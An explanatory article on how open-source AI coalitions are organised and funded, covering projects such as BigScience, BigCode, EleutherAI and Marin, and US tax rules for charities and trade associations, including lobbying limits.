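# How Open-Source AI Coalitions Are Organised and Governed

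## What an open-source AI coalition is and what it has to organise

Open-source software is software that anyone may run, read, change and pass on, under a licence that grants those rights in advance. Its developers publish the source code, the text that programmers write and edit. *The Open Source Definition* (2006), maintained by the Open Source Initiative, a US nonprofit, lists the ten criteria usually used to decide what counts as open source. A licence that meets them requires no royalty and excludes no person, group or field of work, so a business and a genetics laboratory get the same rights. The published code must also be in the form a programmer would choose for making changes, which rules out deliberately scrambled code.

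AI models fit this scheme badly. A language model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. A model has open weights if anyone can download them, whether or not its data and training code are public. A developer who has the weights can run the model and fine-tune it, which means adapting it by further training. But as the Open Source Initiative points out, someone with only the weights cannot reproduce the model or trace a bias to the data that caused it.

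Open-source AI is AI whose developers release its components so that anyone may use, study, change and share them. People disagree about which components developers must release. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the Open Source Initiative, requires the weights, the software used to prepare the data and train the system, all the training data that the developer may legally share, and a detailed description of the rest. Volunteers who tested the definition on existing models found that OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, met it, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not.

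*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) lists what developers share besides models, data and code: evaluation (the benchmarks and leaderboards that compare models), computing power, and non-technical work such as documentation and looking after a community. Some of these are easier to contribute to than others. A speaker of a neglected language can help write test questions without knowing how a model works, whereas work on training takes rare expertise and access to a large cluster of chips.

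### What counts as a coalition

An open-source AI coalition is a group of independent organisations or people that jointly develops, funds or promotes open-source AI. The members make at least some decisions together; accepting contributions from outsiders is not enough. A group that promotes open-source AI counts as a coalition only if its members also share work or money.

A company that releases its own model falls outside this definition. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents a model with 816 billion parameters, whose weights Meta published on 15 October 2026. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, treated the release as a change of direction. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported that Meta was keeping a more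 advanced model, Muse Wonder, to itself. Meta made both choices itself and can choose differently next time. Much of the strongest open-weight work comes from single firms. According to the count in Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), without the models that Meta and the startup Reflection presented that week, Chinese companies would have had more than 20 open-weight models ahead of the best Western one.

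Formal standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, follow a fixed procedure of drafts and votes to produce documents for others to implement. A coalition may also write specifications, but usually alongside code, datasets or models that people can download.

Lobbying is harder to separate out because coalitions also do it. In July 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, published a letter supporting open-weight models. The biggest AI companies except Anthropic signed it, according to Nichols (2026) in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*. Signing such a letter does not commit a company to build or pay for anything. A pure lobby group, like a coalition, has staff and a budget, but it makes nothing that developers can use. The same month, more than 30 companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance, which hopes to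 strengthen industry support for continued access to open-source models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *More than 30 companies form open-source AI alliance*. Whether such a body is a coalition or a lobby depends on what its members go on to build or fund together, not on its name.

### The jobs a coalition has to assign

A few volunteers sharing a folder of code can put off most questions of organisation. Once a project has sponsors, contributors from rival companies or many users, somebody has to do five jobs, and who does them largely determines who controls the project.

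One job of a coalition is to own its trademark, its web address, and its pages on GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers keep code and models. Whoever holds the passwords can lock everyone else out. Names are also valuable in themselves, and Meta's licence, for example, requires developers who build on Llama to keep "Llama" in the names of their models.

An informal group will struggle to receive money, hire staff or sign a contract for computing time, so it either sets up a legal entity or uses one that belongs to an established foundation. Sponsors often give computing time instead of cash, which gives whoever deals with the computing centre power similar to a treasurer's. In BigScience, a volunteer workshop that trained the language model BLOOM, only the company Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators.

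When two contributors want incompatible changes, someone has to make the final decision. Some organisations separate this job from control of the budget. *Public Sector Open Source Program Offices* (2026) describes how VNG, the association of Dutch municipalities, has one steering group for finance and broad strategy and another that plans the projects and carries out the technical roadmap. This split can appeal to a coalition because it lets sponsors buy influence over spending without gaining the right to change the code.

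Somebody must also decide when a version is ready for release and which licence to use. Releasing model weights is close to final, since the developer cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. A bad release of ordinary software is less serious because the next version can fix it.

The last job is to speak in public. Companies that agree on a file format may disagree sharply about regulation, so a coalition needs a rule on who may sign a letter to a legislature on its behalf.

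Tax law particularly affects this last job, and its rules differ between kinds of nonprofit. A nonprofit is an organisation that may not pay out its surplus to owners. One kind is a charity, which in the United States falls under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. It serves a public purpose, its donors can deduct their gifts, and the law limits its lobbying. Another kind is a trade association under section 501(c)(6), which serves the common interests of an industry and may lobby without a fixed limit. The word "nonprofit" alone therefore does not show whether a coalition's legal body exists for the public or for its industry. The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and other bodies, has one of each, according to its 2025 statement on its incorporation.

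### Who decides in open language-model projects

Interviews give the closest view of how projects divide these jobs in practice. Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia, mostly for 30 to 60 minutes each. They first selected the 250 most downloaded base models on Hugging Face among those that other people had adapted more than 100 times. This sample included no community-run projects, so the researchers added projects they knew of; 11 of the 17 interviewees represent models added this way. The study can therefore show what arrangements exist but not how common each one is. It also over-represents well-known successes and relies on developers' accounts of their own projects. One of the four authors works at Hugging Face, which ran or coordinated two of the projects.

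The researchers sorted the projects into five organisational models. Meta's Llama is company-led, with Meta's staff making the decisions and outsiders able to make requests. Ai2, a single research institute, has similar authority over OLMo, but its reliance on donors and partners gives them some soft power. In OpenGPT-X, a multi-institute project led by the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, ten German research centres, universities and companies divided the work through a grant agreement.

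Grassroots projects combine a core group with many volunteers, and the researchers distinguished these projects by type of sponsor. The nonprofit SpeakLeash Foundation sponsors the Polish Bielik models. Its founders make the critical decisions about training, while volunteers have built data-collection tools and supplied more than 60,000 responses to surveys on toxic language. The company Hugging Face sponsored BigScience, a workshop of over 1,000 people in which Hugging Face's chief scientific officer had the final say.

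Nonprofit and company sponsorship can be hard to tell apart. Aya, a multilingual project with more than 3,000 contributors, is listed under nonprofit sponsorship in the study's results but under company sponsorship in its discussion. The inconsistency is understandable because Aya's sponsor was the nonprofit arm of Cohere, a startup. A sponsor's nonprofit status is weak evidence of independence when the sponsor is closely tied to one company.

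Collaboration on all five models widened mainly after release. During the first and most expensive phase of training, developers worked only with selected partners who could bring data, expertise or computing power. An interviewee from Ai2 called the methods "a very closely guarded secret" across the field. Collaboration widened only slightly in the refinement phase that followed. Hugging Face, for instance, gave a few startups unfinished versions of its SmolLM model to test. The interviewee from Meta said that after release, Llama and its derivatives were downloaded 650 million times and people uploaded about 60,000 modified versions.

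Linåker and colleagues conclude that openness varies more within each project over time than between projects. The timing matters for control because a few people choose the data, languages and design early on, while most of those who join later adapt the finished model with little direct contact with its makers. The number of downloads or contributors is therefore a poor measure of shared control.

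### Why computing power makes AI harder to share out

A volunteer can improve ordinary software in small pieces, by correcting one function on a laptop, testing it and sending it to a maintainer, who has authority to accept changes. Training a large model can't be split up this way because it combines data, code and hardware in long runs that a team has to plan well ahead. A partner who arrives late may disrupt the whole series of experiments.

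Training even a small model takes a lot of computing. The Fraunhofer IAIS interviewee said that training Teuken-7B, the OpenGPT-X model, took 800,000 hours of chip time, or about 91 years on a single chip, not counting experiments. Muse Spark Open has more than 100 times as many parameters. Using a finished model takes far less computing, and Meta advertises Muse Spark Open for Apple desktop computers. That helps people who want to run or adapt the model, but it doesn't give them a say in how the next one is made.

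Cost probably also weakens an old check on dominant sponsors. Contributors who dislike the direction of an open-source program can fork it, meaning they copy the code and develop it separately. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-Hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne, Ye and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which the threat of a fork pushed dominant contributors to keep the others content. Anyone can still fork and fine-tune a set of published weights, but redoing the choices that went into the original training requires a computing cluster, which few dissenters have.

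Projects without their own computing power depend on whoever will lend it. BigScience trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, and SpeakLeash used the Polish computing centre Cyfronet. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) argues that scarce computing power concentrates influence in a few hands even where code and models are open. A coalition can hold code in common through a licence and a shared account, but it has to find computing power for each new model.

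### Three cases

A group usually counts as an open-source AI coalition if independent parties build or fund something open together and share at least some of the five jobs.

Meta's Llama fails on the second, so it is a company project, though one with a very large following. Meta worked with others, and gave the research programme AI Singapore early access, but it kept the decisions and the licence terms for itself. Firms above a certain number of users need a special licence. A developer at China's Ant Group told Linåker and colleagues that he could not apply for the Llama licence at all, because his identity papers placed him in mainland China.

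PyTorch, a software framework that many researchers use to build and train neural networks, moved from control by one company to governance by a coalition. Other companies already contributed code while Meta governed PyTorch alone. Osborne and colleagues found that external companies wrote roughly a fifth of the code changes in PyTorch and two comparable projects. In September 2022, Meta donated PyTorch to the Linux Foundation, an established host for shared software, where member companies of the new PyTorch Foundation pay fees and sit on a governing board. The PyTorch Foundation is a coalition because its members share the funding and some of the decisions, though that alone doesn't show how far Meta's influence fell.

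The AI Alliance is a broader coalition, with more than 180 member organisations when it incorporated in June 2025. It describes its work as building, advocating and educating. Its charity and its trade association each have a board for money and legal affairs, while project leaders make the daily technical decisions. Under its governance rules, the Alliance itself runs only what it calls Managed Projects. Supported Projects and Member Projects stay under the control of the members that brought them, so a company's model can appear on the Alliance's website and still belong entirely to that company.

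## Projects run by volunteers and workshops

The PyTorch Foundation and the AI Alliance have boards, budgets and legal entities. Several well-known open models came from groups that started with much less, often just a chat server, some shared documents and computing time on somebody else's machine. Such a group can start quickly and take in almost anyone, but it has trouble meeting deadlines and keeping people for years.

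### How BigScience built BLOOM

BigScience grew out of talks that Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face held in late 2020 and early 2021 with GENCI and IDRIS, the French public bodies behind the Jean Zay supercomputer. They discussed what AI researchers could do with the machine's nearly 2,700 chips. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), an account by some of the organisers, reports that the talks soon turned to training a language model with about 100 billion parameters. Companies were training most models of that size in private. The applicants for computing time promised that people outside the richest American laboratories would help to define and examine this one.

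The project started once GENCI had awarded the computing time, according to *BLOOM* (2022), the paper describing the finished model. Hugging Face and French language-technology researchers founded it. The machine, the host company and the rough size of the model were therefore settled before most participants joined.

Linåker and colleagues report that the organisers then recruited in two rounds, starting with 200 to 300 targeted invitations and following with an open call. The organisers looked for national libraries, advocacy groups and university departments in regions where they had few contacts. More than 1,200 people from over 250 organisations eventually registered.

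Participants worked in groups, each with a few chairs, on subjects such as finding data, testing the model, engineering and law. The number of groups grew from the ten first proposed to 30, because anyone could suggest a new one and join several. The chairs held a call every two weeks. Most other discussion took place on Hugging Face's own Slack, a workplace chat service, where volunteers had guest accounts.

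The groups were supposed to decide by consensus. Before going ahead with a decision, they had to address the concerns of everyone who was directly affected or had relevant expertise. Discussion was mainly in writing so that people in distant time zones could take part, although the organisers found that subtle points needed live meetings. For the project's ethical charter, they combined fortnightly meetings with written comments, then put the last version to participants in a questionnaire. This reached people who had no time for ethical debates, but it meant less discussion of each point.

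Reaching consensus was difficult because the supercomputer was available only for a fixed period. Ideally, the data groups would have agreed on rules for handling data, then found sources, then cleaned and analysed them, but the schedule forced them to do much of this work at once. When a deadline approached and the groups had not settled a matter, Hugging Face often assigned its own people to resolve it. Between 12 and 45 of its employees worked on BigScience full-time. Hugging Face also kept the final say and handled all contact with the computing centre. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved what it did without the company's resources.

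BigScience released BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, in July 2022, about 18 months after the project began. Akiki and colleagues could identify 365 people who contributed directly to the released work, fewer than a third of those who had registered. The count probably misses people who only advised or organised, but it shows that a project can have far fewer contributors than registrants.

### What informality made easy and hard

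The organisers considered several times whether BigScience should become a legal entity. They decided against it mainly because the paperwork would have taken too long for such a short project. Informality also helped with recruitment. An engineer at a technology company could join as a private individual, whereas joining an established consortium would have required approval from several layers of managers. The project also avoided the cost of administering its own organisation.

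Other companies also found it harder to take part if their legal departments had a strong say in what employees did, because those departments had no counterpart at BigScience to deal with. BigScience could not pay contributors or cover expenses other than computing, such as licence fees for data. Every task depended on somebody's continued enthusiasm and on how busy that person was at work.

An informal group also cannot sign a contract or accept liability. If somebody had sued over BLOOM's training data, the claim would presumably have fallen on individual participants or on Hugging Face. A host company that carries this risk has a good reason to want the final say over decisions, so informality tends to give the host more power even when nobody intends it to.

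### The argument over committees

A developer from EleutherAI, a rival volunteer project, told Linåker and colleagues that BigScience was "done by committee", which was "not a great way to govern a research project". The developer complained that committees take a lot of time and work. They also tend to produce compromises, because the dozens of people who have to follow a decision seldom really agree on it.

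Some of the participants' comments support this criticism. In a survey at the end of BigScience, they rated communication within their groups highly but communication between groups much lower. Most of their suggestions for next time were for more steering, more funding or the chance to join earlier. However, only 24 people answered, and almost 70% of them would have joined a follow-up project.

Akiki and colleagues concede that far fewer people, in a handful of modelling and engineering groups, could have trained a multilingual model by filtering an existing collection of web text. They think this would have defeated the workshop's purpose of letting a wider range of people shape the technology while its goals were still open. Participants chose which languages to include and looked for sources in them, instead of taking whatever text was available on the web. Thirty legal scholars spent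 a week examining the law on language models in different countries. The workshop also produced at least 16 papers besides the model and its dataset. EleutherAI benefited too, because several people its members met at BigScience later became prominent contributors to its projects.

The critic is probably right about speed, and the organisers are right that a small team could not have supplied the same range of knowledge. But a project can consult widely without setting its timetable by consensus. The organisers recommend that future projects put significant resources into programme managers early. BigScience had two, one of them part-time, for 30 working groups.

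### BigCode's two stewards

BigCode, which trained models to write computer code, began as a successor to BigScience with a firmer structure. Harm de Vries of ServiceNow, a business-software company, proposed it to Wolf, and their companies signed a research collaboration agreement that set out what the project would do. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) describes who made the decisions, who paid and how the project handled data.

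One person from each company led BigCode's steering committee. Working groups made technical decisions. Disputes went first to the group's lead and, as a last resort, to the committee, which could break a tie. Applicants needed a professional background in research and time to spare. By May 2023 the project had 675 participants from 62 countries.

The card also gives an unusually full account of the resources the project used. ServiceNow supplied the chips for a first small model, and Hugging Face supplied 512 for the main one, StarCoder, whose base version took about 320,000 hours of chip time. Hugging Face paid crowd workers $39,000 to label data. The companies' staff did the equivalent of six full-time jobs. Hughes and colleagues estimate that the more than 600 volunteers together contributed at least as much, so the average volunteer may have done only about 1% of a full-time job.

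ServiceNow had spent several months collecting source code before BigCode's public launch, and the companies had already chosen the model they wanted to match. Volunteers still influenced the result. Legal specialists, for instance, helped identify 193 permissive licences, which more than doubled the dataset. Programmers who had never joined BigCode also had a limited say, since they could check whether the dataset included their code and ask for its removal.

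### EleutherAI becomes a nonprofit

EleutherAI started without a sponsor in charge or a list of members. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened it in July 2020 as a server on Discord, a chat service, for people who wanted to make a public equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3. According to Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) in *EleutherAI*, somebody with an idea would run the first experiments alone, then recruit volunteers in the chat, and ask for a share of the group's donated computing time once the plan was clear enough. Because nearly all discussion was public, newcomers could read back through it and start helping. Some people with little background in computing were leading projects within weeks.

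EleutherAI's volunteers built GPT-NeoX-20B this way. It was the largest publicly available English language model when they released it in February 2022. The cloud company CoreWeave provided the chips. The volunteers, who had day jobs, forgot to plan enough storage for the copies of the model they saved during training. They decided to move files by hand but forgot more than once, and the run crashed.

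Volunteers also left. Phang and colleagues write that initially keen people often delivered late or not at all. After the release of GPT-NeoX-20B, several leaders left to found organisations or take jobs, and others went where more was happening. In a retrospective, EleutherAI calls the months from April to July 2022 its "identity crisis". Leahy, who left to start the research organisation Conjecture, had found that volunteers would not do boring work without pay. Stella Biderman, who stayed, concluded that the group could not teach people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and expect them to keep working for nothing. She spent that summer planning a nonprofit research institute.

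When EleutherAI incorporated in early 2023, it said the main reason was that most contributors could not keep up advanced research on top of a 40-hour working week. By then, more than 20 regular contributors were doing research full-time. Biderman told The NonProfit Times that a formal organisation could employ people and plan longer projects. EleutherAI's chief engineer, Shivanshu Purohit, added that nonprofit status had allowed it to receive funding from Hugging Face and Stability AI, a company that makes open image models. Donors had already given the informal group some money and computing time, so the bigger change was probably that EleutherAI could now employ people.

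Recognition as a 501(c)(3) charity took longer. *Eleutherai Institute*, a profile by the data site Holdings, dates it to November 2023 and puts the institute's annual revenue at $2.8 million. Foundations have joined the companies as funders. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* lists grants from Open Philanthropy and the Omidyar Network. The institute still had to compete for staff after incorporating. Biderman told the Chronicle that employees had tripled or quadrupled their pay by moving to companies such as OpenAI and Google.

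EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. It still works mainly on its public server. The core team controls GPT-NeoX, its software for training models, and the LM Evaluation Harness, its software for testing them. The developer who criticised committees told Linåker and colleagues that thousands of users run the testing software in their own products and services, so a careless change could break many other people's work. Elsewhere on the server, volunteers start and organise their own projects. If somebody proposes an official project that no employee has time to lead, the staff may ask that person to lead it.

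EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* offers research communities grants, computing time and fiscal sponsorship, in which a nonprofit receives and manages money for a group that is not a legal entity. BigScience could have used such a sponsor to hold money without creating its own legal entity.

### Marin opens the work from the first day

Marin shares its code, data, experiments and mistakes as it works, whereas most open projects publish a model after finishing it. Marin invites anyone to contribute, and its researchers describe each experiment on a public GitHub page so outsiders can comment before the result is known.

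David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin at Stanford University in 2024 with chips that Google lent to researchers. Hall (2026) recalls in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that their first model, with 8 billion parameters, matched or beat a Llama model of the same size on 16 of 19 tests. The next model had 32 billion parameters, and on most days one person kept its training going, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). The run, which began on chips that Google could take back at any time, became unstable. Hall concluded that Marin had more or less reached the limit of what one full-time person could do with borrowed equipment.

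In 2025 Marin joined Open Athena, a nonprofit founded a year earlier to bring advanced AI to universities. Within about a year, Marin's full-time staff grew from one to ten. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the nonprofit employs all of Marin's full-time engineers. The family foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, donated the computing time for a much larger model.

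That model has 535 billion parameters, about two-thirds as many as Meta's Muse Spark Open. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that it finished pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, on 5 November 2026. Open Athena had expected this to take until 1 December. A week before pretraining finished, Marin released Snowball, a model with 67 billion parameters. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) puts Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. This is a strong result for ten people, but by then Marin had an employer and a large donor. Marin is now more like one nonprofit's laboratory, open to outsiders, than a coalition.

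### Taking part without sharing authority

A project can be easy to join and still give its participants little authority. Anyone can read and write on EleutherAI's server, and its staff welcome advice on their main software but make the decisions themselves. BigScience worked in an invitation-only Slack that outsiders could not see, as Phang and colleagues point out, but its rules required its groups to answer objections from the people a decision affected. At Marin, anyone can follow a training run live, and Hall names the team members who made the main choices about the model's design and data.

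BigCode shared authority mainly between two companies. Its original core team consisted entirely of their employees, and volunteers needed the steering committee's approval to lead a new working group. The companies also provided the computing clusters. In BigScience, too, the company that controlled access to the computing made the final decisions, even though the machine was public.

How much this matters depends on whether participants who disagree can fork the work. Users of EleutherAI's testing software can fork it on ordinary computers, but a BigScience working group that objected to the plan for BLOOM would have needed its own grant of supercomputer time.

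## Charity or trade association: the two United States tax forms

EleutherAI became a charity and could then take grants from foundations as well as money from companies. Coalitions led by companies often form a trade association instead. Charities and trade associations are both nonprofits that pay no federal income tax on their main work, but they serve different people and follow different rules on political activity. Congress and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, set the rules, and the IRS decides whether a group qualifies.

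### Whom each form may serve

Section 501(c)(3) lists the purposes a charity may pursue, such as education, science and the relief of poverty. A trade association under section 501(c)(6) must improve conditions for a whole line of business and get meaningful support from its members, according to the IRS's *Exemption requirements*. It may not exist to perform services for individual members, or to run the kind of business that others run for profit, even if that business only covers its costs.

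A line of business usually means an entire industry. The IRS excludes groups of companies that market a particular brand, so an association only for firms that build on one company's model might not qualify. An association can also be too broad. Gniady's *IRS Continues to Close Open-Source Software Out of Tax-Exempt Universe* describes how the IRS refused trade-association status in 2025 to a group that promoted open-source blockchain software. The IRS objected that the software could benefit many kinds of business and that the group had no specific industry. It is easier to describe developers of open models as an industry than to describe everyone who might use AI as one.

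The two forms also suit different funders. Donors can deduct gifts to a charity but not to a trade association, as Williamson explains in *FOSS Nonprofits*. This matters less to companies, which can usually deduct association dues as a business expense, except the share that pays for lobbying. Many large foundations consider only charities for grants. But a charity must get the IRS to recognise its status, while a trade association can operate without applying.

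Charities may not take part in election campaigns (Joint Committee on Taxation, *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment*, 2022). Trade associations may do some campaign work as long as it is not their main activity (Congressional Research Service, 2010), and they may lobby without limit. Both types of organisation report their political work on Schedule C of their annual return, which they must make public.

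### What counts as lobbying

A charity can do a lot of policy work without lobbying. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990)* (2025) define direct lobbying as a message to a legislator, a legislator's staff or certain other officials that refers to specific legislation and expresses a view on it. Grassroots lobbying is aimed at the public and must usually also encourage people to act, for example by giving a senator's phone number or supplying a petition. An article that argues against an AI bill without encouraging readers to act is therefore not usually lobbying.

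These definitions apply to charities that choose the spending test explained below. For other charities, the IRS generally counts any advocacy for or against legislation as lobbying.

A charity can publish policy research that argues for one side, and send it to legislators, without this counting as lobbying, if the research presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusions. Lobbying also excludes answering a legislative committee's written request for technical advice and contacting a legislature about a threat to the charity's own existence, powers or tax status. A bill to restrict the release of model weights would probably not qualify as such a threat if it only narrowed what the charity could do in future.

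For a charity, legislation means action by Congress, a state legislature, a local council or voters in a referendum. Comments on an agency's draft rule do not count unless their main purpose is to influence legislation. Trade associations must use a wider definition when they calculate the lobbying share of their dues. They must also include the cost of direct contact with the president, cabinet-level officials and certain other senior officials to influence official decisions. A meeting at the White House about export controls could therefore count as lobbying for an association but not for a charity.

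### How much a charity may spend on lobbying

By default, lobbying may not be a substantial part of a charity's activities, a test that Political Law Briefing (2026) calls vague. Most charities, but not churches or private foundations, can file a form with the IRS to use a spending test under section 501(h) instead.

The test uses the money a charity spends on its mission in a year, including administration and the lobbying itself but excluding payments to a separate fundraising unit. Section 4911 of the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code* lets the charity spend a falling share of this money on lobbying, and the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the same rates. A charity that spends $3 million on its mission has the following allowance:

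| Part of the year's spending | Share allowed | Lobbying allowed |
|---|---:|---:|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $1.5 million | 5% | $75,000 |
| Total: $3 million | | $300,000 |

The charity can spend its full $300,000 allowance on direct lobbying if it does no grassroots lobbying. It can spend at most a quarter of the allowance, $75,000, on grassroots lobbying.

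The lobbying allowance reaches its cap of $1 million when a charity spends $17 million. A charity that spends $100 million has the same cap, so it can use only 1% of its spending for lobbying. Congress set these amounts in 1976 and has not raised them for inflation.

A charity that exceeds a limit owes a tax on the excess but does not immediately lose its exemption. Suppose the $3 million charity spends $280,000 on lobbying, of which $100,000 is grassroots. It is within its total allowance but $25,000 over the grassroots limit, so it owes 25% of the excess, or $6,250. It would lose its exemption if its average over four years exceeded 150% of either limit. If its size stayed the same, that would mean averaging more than $450,000 a year on all lobbying or $112,500 on grassroots lobbying.

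The test suits coalitions with many volunteers because it counts only money, and a volunteer's visit to a senator may cost the charity nothing. A charity that keeps the default test has to describe such visits on Schedule C even if it spent nothing on them.

A coalition cannot multiply its lobbying allowance by creating several charities under common control. If one charity controls another's decisions on legislation, or has enough people on the other's board to do so, the law treats them as one organisation for the spending test. This rule covers only charities, so lobbying by a separate trade association does not count against a charity's allowance unless the charity helps to pay for it.

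### What happens to a member's dues

Companies can normally deduct business costs from their taxable income, but section 162(e) excludes lobbying costs, including payments to an association to lobby on their behalf.

Suppose an association collects $1 million in dues and spends $400,000, or 40%, on lobbying. A company that pays $50,000 in dues can deduct $30,000 but not the remaining $20,000. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, the lost deduction costs the company $4,200.

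The 40% is a share of dues, even if the association has other income. If it also earned $1 million from conferences, the $400,000 it spent on lobbying would be only a fifth of its income, but it would still have to count the whole amount against its members' dues.

The association must give its members a reasonable estimate of the lobbying share of their dues when it bills them or when they pay. The AI Alliance's trade association, for instance, warns prospective members that this share is not deductible. An association that sends no notice owes tax on the lobbying share at the highest corporate rate, according to the IRS's *Proxy tax*. The association in the example would owe $84,000, of which $4,200 would relate to the company's dues. The company could then deduct its full $50,000.

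An association can pay the proxy tax instead of sending notices, but this makes little sense if many of its members are universities or charities. These members don't deduct their dues, so a notice doesn't raise their taxes, whereas the proxy tax would apply to their share as well.

An association that underestimates its lobbying also owes proxy tax. If it told members that 30% of their dues would go to lobbying but spent 40%, it would owe tax on the $100,000 shortfall. The IRS may waive the tax if the estimate was reasonable and the association adds the shortfall to its next estimate. The IRS exempts some associations from having to notify members, including those whose only lobbying is in-house work costing $2,000 or less and those that get more than 90% of their dues from charities and public bodies.

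### Why open-source groups struggle to become charities

The IRS used to approve many open-source groups as charities, including, in 2003, the Mozilla Foundation, which owns the company that makes the Firefox browser. Around 2010, it began telling examiners to refer applications involving open-source software to their managers. It claimed in an internal watch list that the members of such groups were usually the businesses or technicians who profited from the software.

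Williamson, a lawyer who advised some applicants, writes that average waits rose from about nine months to perhaps two or three years. Examiners also asked groups whether they would change their licences to forbid commercial use. Agreeing would have meant giving up open-source licences, which must allow commercial use.

One common objection is that a charity may not serve private interests, whether its founders' or outsiders', more than incidentally. The objection is clearest when particular companies gain. The accounting firm EY (2018) describes a refusal in which board members had ties to companies that sold maintenance services through the software. In the IRS's *Determination Letter 202405013* (2024), the main beneficiaries were board members and the company that owned the software's copyright.

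In *Determination Letter 202422013* (2024), the IRS made a similar objection to a group that ran open AI programming competitions. A company hosted the competitions on its platform and had an employee on the group's board. The company's parent supplied most of the prize money, and other sponsors got publicity and access to possible recruits. Entry was free and the group published its own code, but competitors owned any research that came out of the competitions. The IRS concluded that the group served the private interests of its sponsors and participants, and that its work benefited the whole for-profit AI industry.

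A coalition can reduce this risk by keeping sponsors off its board, opening contracts to competition and publishing its results. It can do much less about the objection the IRS raised against the Yorba Foundation, a small San Francisco nonprofit.

Yorba made photo, video and other programs for GNOME, a desktop system for Linux computers, and about 90% of its activity was writing software. More than four years after Yorba applied for charitable status, the IRS (2014) proposed to refuse it, mainly because Yorba had a substantial purpose that was not one the law allows for charities. Yorba's licences let anyone use its programs for anything, including business and political campaigns. The Supreme Court had held in 1945 that a single substantial purpose of this kind disqualifies a group, however many good purposes it has.

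Yorba had argued that its work helped poor people, taught programming, advanced science and amounted to a public work. The IRS rejected each argument. Yorba did not know who its users were, so it could not show that they were poor. People might learn from its source code, but the IRS considered this incidental because Yorba offered little instruction. The agency regarded the programming as routine product development.

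The public-work argument compared software with the roads and parks that charities may build. The IRS had accepted a charity that cleaned up a public lake because the benefits went mainly to the general public. It refused to extend this reasoning to software because software is not a physical facility and governments do not ordinarily provide it. Private people also owned much of Yorba's code. Finally, the IRS had not found "any authority for the proposition that the world is a community". Yorba could not afford a legal fight and did not plan to appeal.

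The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, replied that the refusal clashed with freedoms that define free software, such as the freedom to run a program for any purpose. EFF accepted that the IRS had reason to worry about people using nonprofits to avoid tax, but argued that this concern should not block legitimate open-source groups. Gniady adds that some open licences help keep private benefit incidental because they require anyone who distributes an altered version to make it open too.

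The IRS's argument about licences seems too broad. Companies can also use published scientific research for profit, yet IRS regulations treat open publication as evidence that research serves the public. The point about product development is harder to answer, because Yorba described its programs as a free alternative to software costing up to $1,000 a licence.

Some commentary takes a middle position. The legal commentary *More 501(c)(3) Rejections* argues that open-source groups should not qualify if they have little connection to a charitable purpose or mainly benefit businesses. Bloomberg Tax's *Open-Source Coders Who Benefit the Public Should Be Tax-Exempt* (2025) asks the IRS to recognise open-source software as charitable when it serves education, civic life or public infrastructure, which would exclude much general-purpose software.

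Williamson found that between 2010 and 2014 the IRS usually approved groups whose software served traditional charitable or educational purposes, such as disaster relief or medical records in developing countries. It usually refused groups that made general tools. After the IRS abolished the watch list and changed its procedures, Williamson thought the hardest period for applicants was probably over.

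Recent refusals suggest that open-source groups may struggle to qualify as charities. In *Determination Letter 202530014* (2025), the IRS refused charity status to a group that developed open-source software and standards mainly for schools, nonprofits and public bodies, because anyone else could also use the software. The IRS also objected to the group's plans to pay its founder's company for technical support.

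In its *Determination Letter 202550032* (2025), the IRS denied tax-exempt status to a group whose software helped people get around internet censorship, although it had approved a group with the same aim, Brave New Software, about a decade earlier. It objected that the software benefited businesses that would otherwise have to develop or buy something similar. The IRS applied similar reasoning to a maker of tools for changing mobile apps, in a letter reproduced in GiftLaw's *Tax-Exempt Status Denied for Software Organization* (2026).

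These letters set no precedent, and because they are all refusals, they don't show how many similar groups succeeded. EleutherAI gained charitable status in the same period. A group that does original research and publishes its results probably has a better case than one that mainly maintains a tool. Refused groups can challenge the IRS in court after using its internal appeals process, but few small projects can easily afford to. The OSET Institute, which develops voting software, won approval after seven years and more than $100,000 in legal fees.

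### Apache and the Linux Foundation

The Apache Software Foundation is a charity and the Linux Foundation is a trade association, although both support software that competing companies use. An individual can deduct a gift to Apache, while a company can deduct its Linux Foundation dues as a business expense, except for any share spent on lobbying. The Linux Foundation can openly promote its members' business interests, but Apache has to justify its work as a benefit to the public.

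Apache gained its tax status before the IRS became stricter about open-source groups. Williamson uses it as an example of the general-purpose software projects that the IRS once approved, so copying Apache's charter may not get a new coalition the same result. The Linux Foundation's status may be easier for a coalition of companies to obtain, but the blockchain refusal shows that approval is not automatic.

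### Two invented cases

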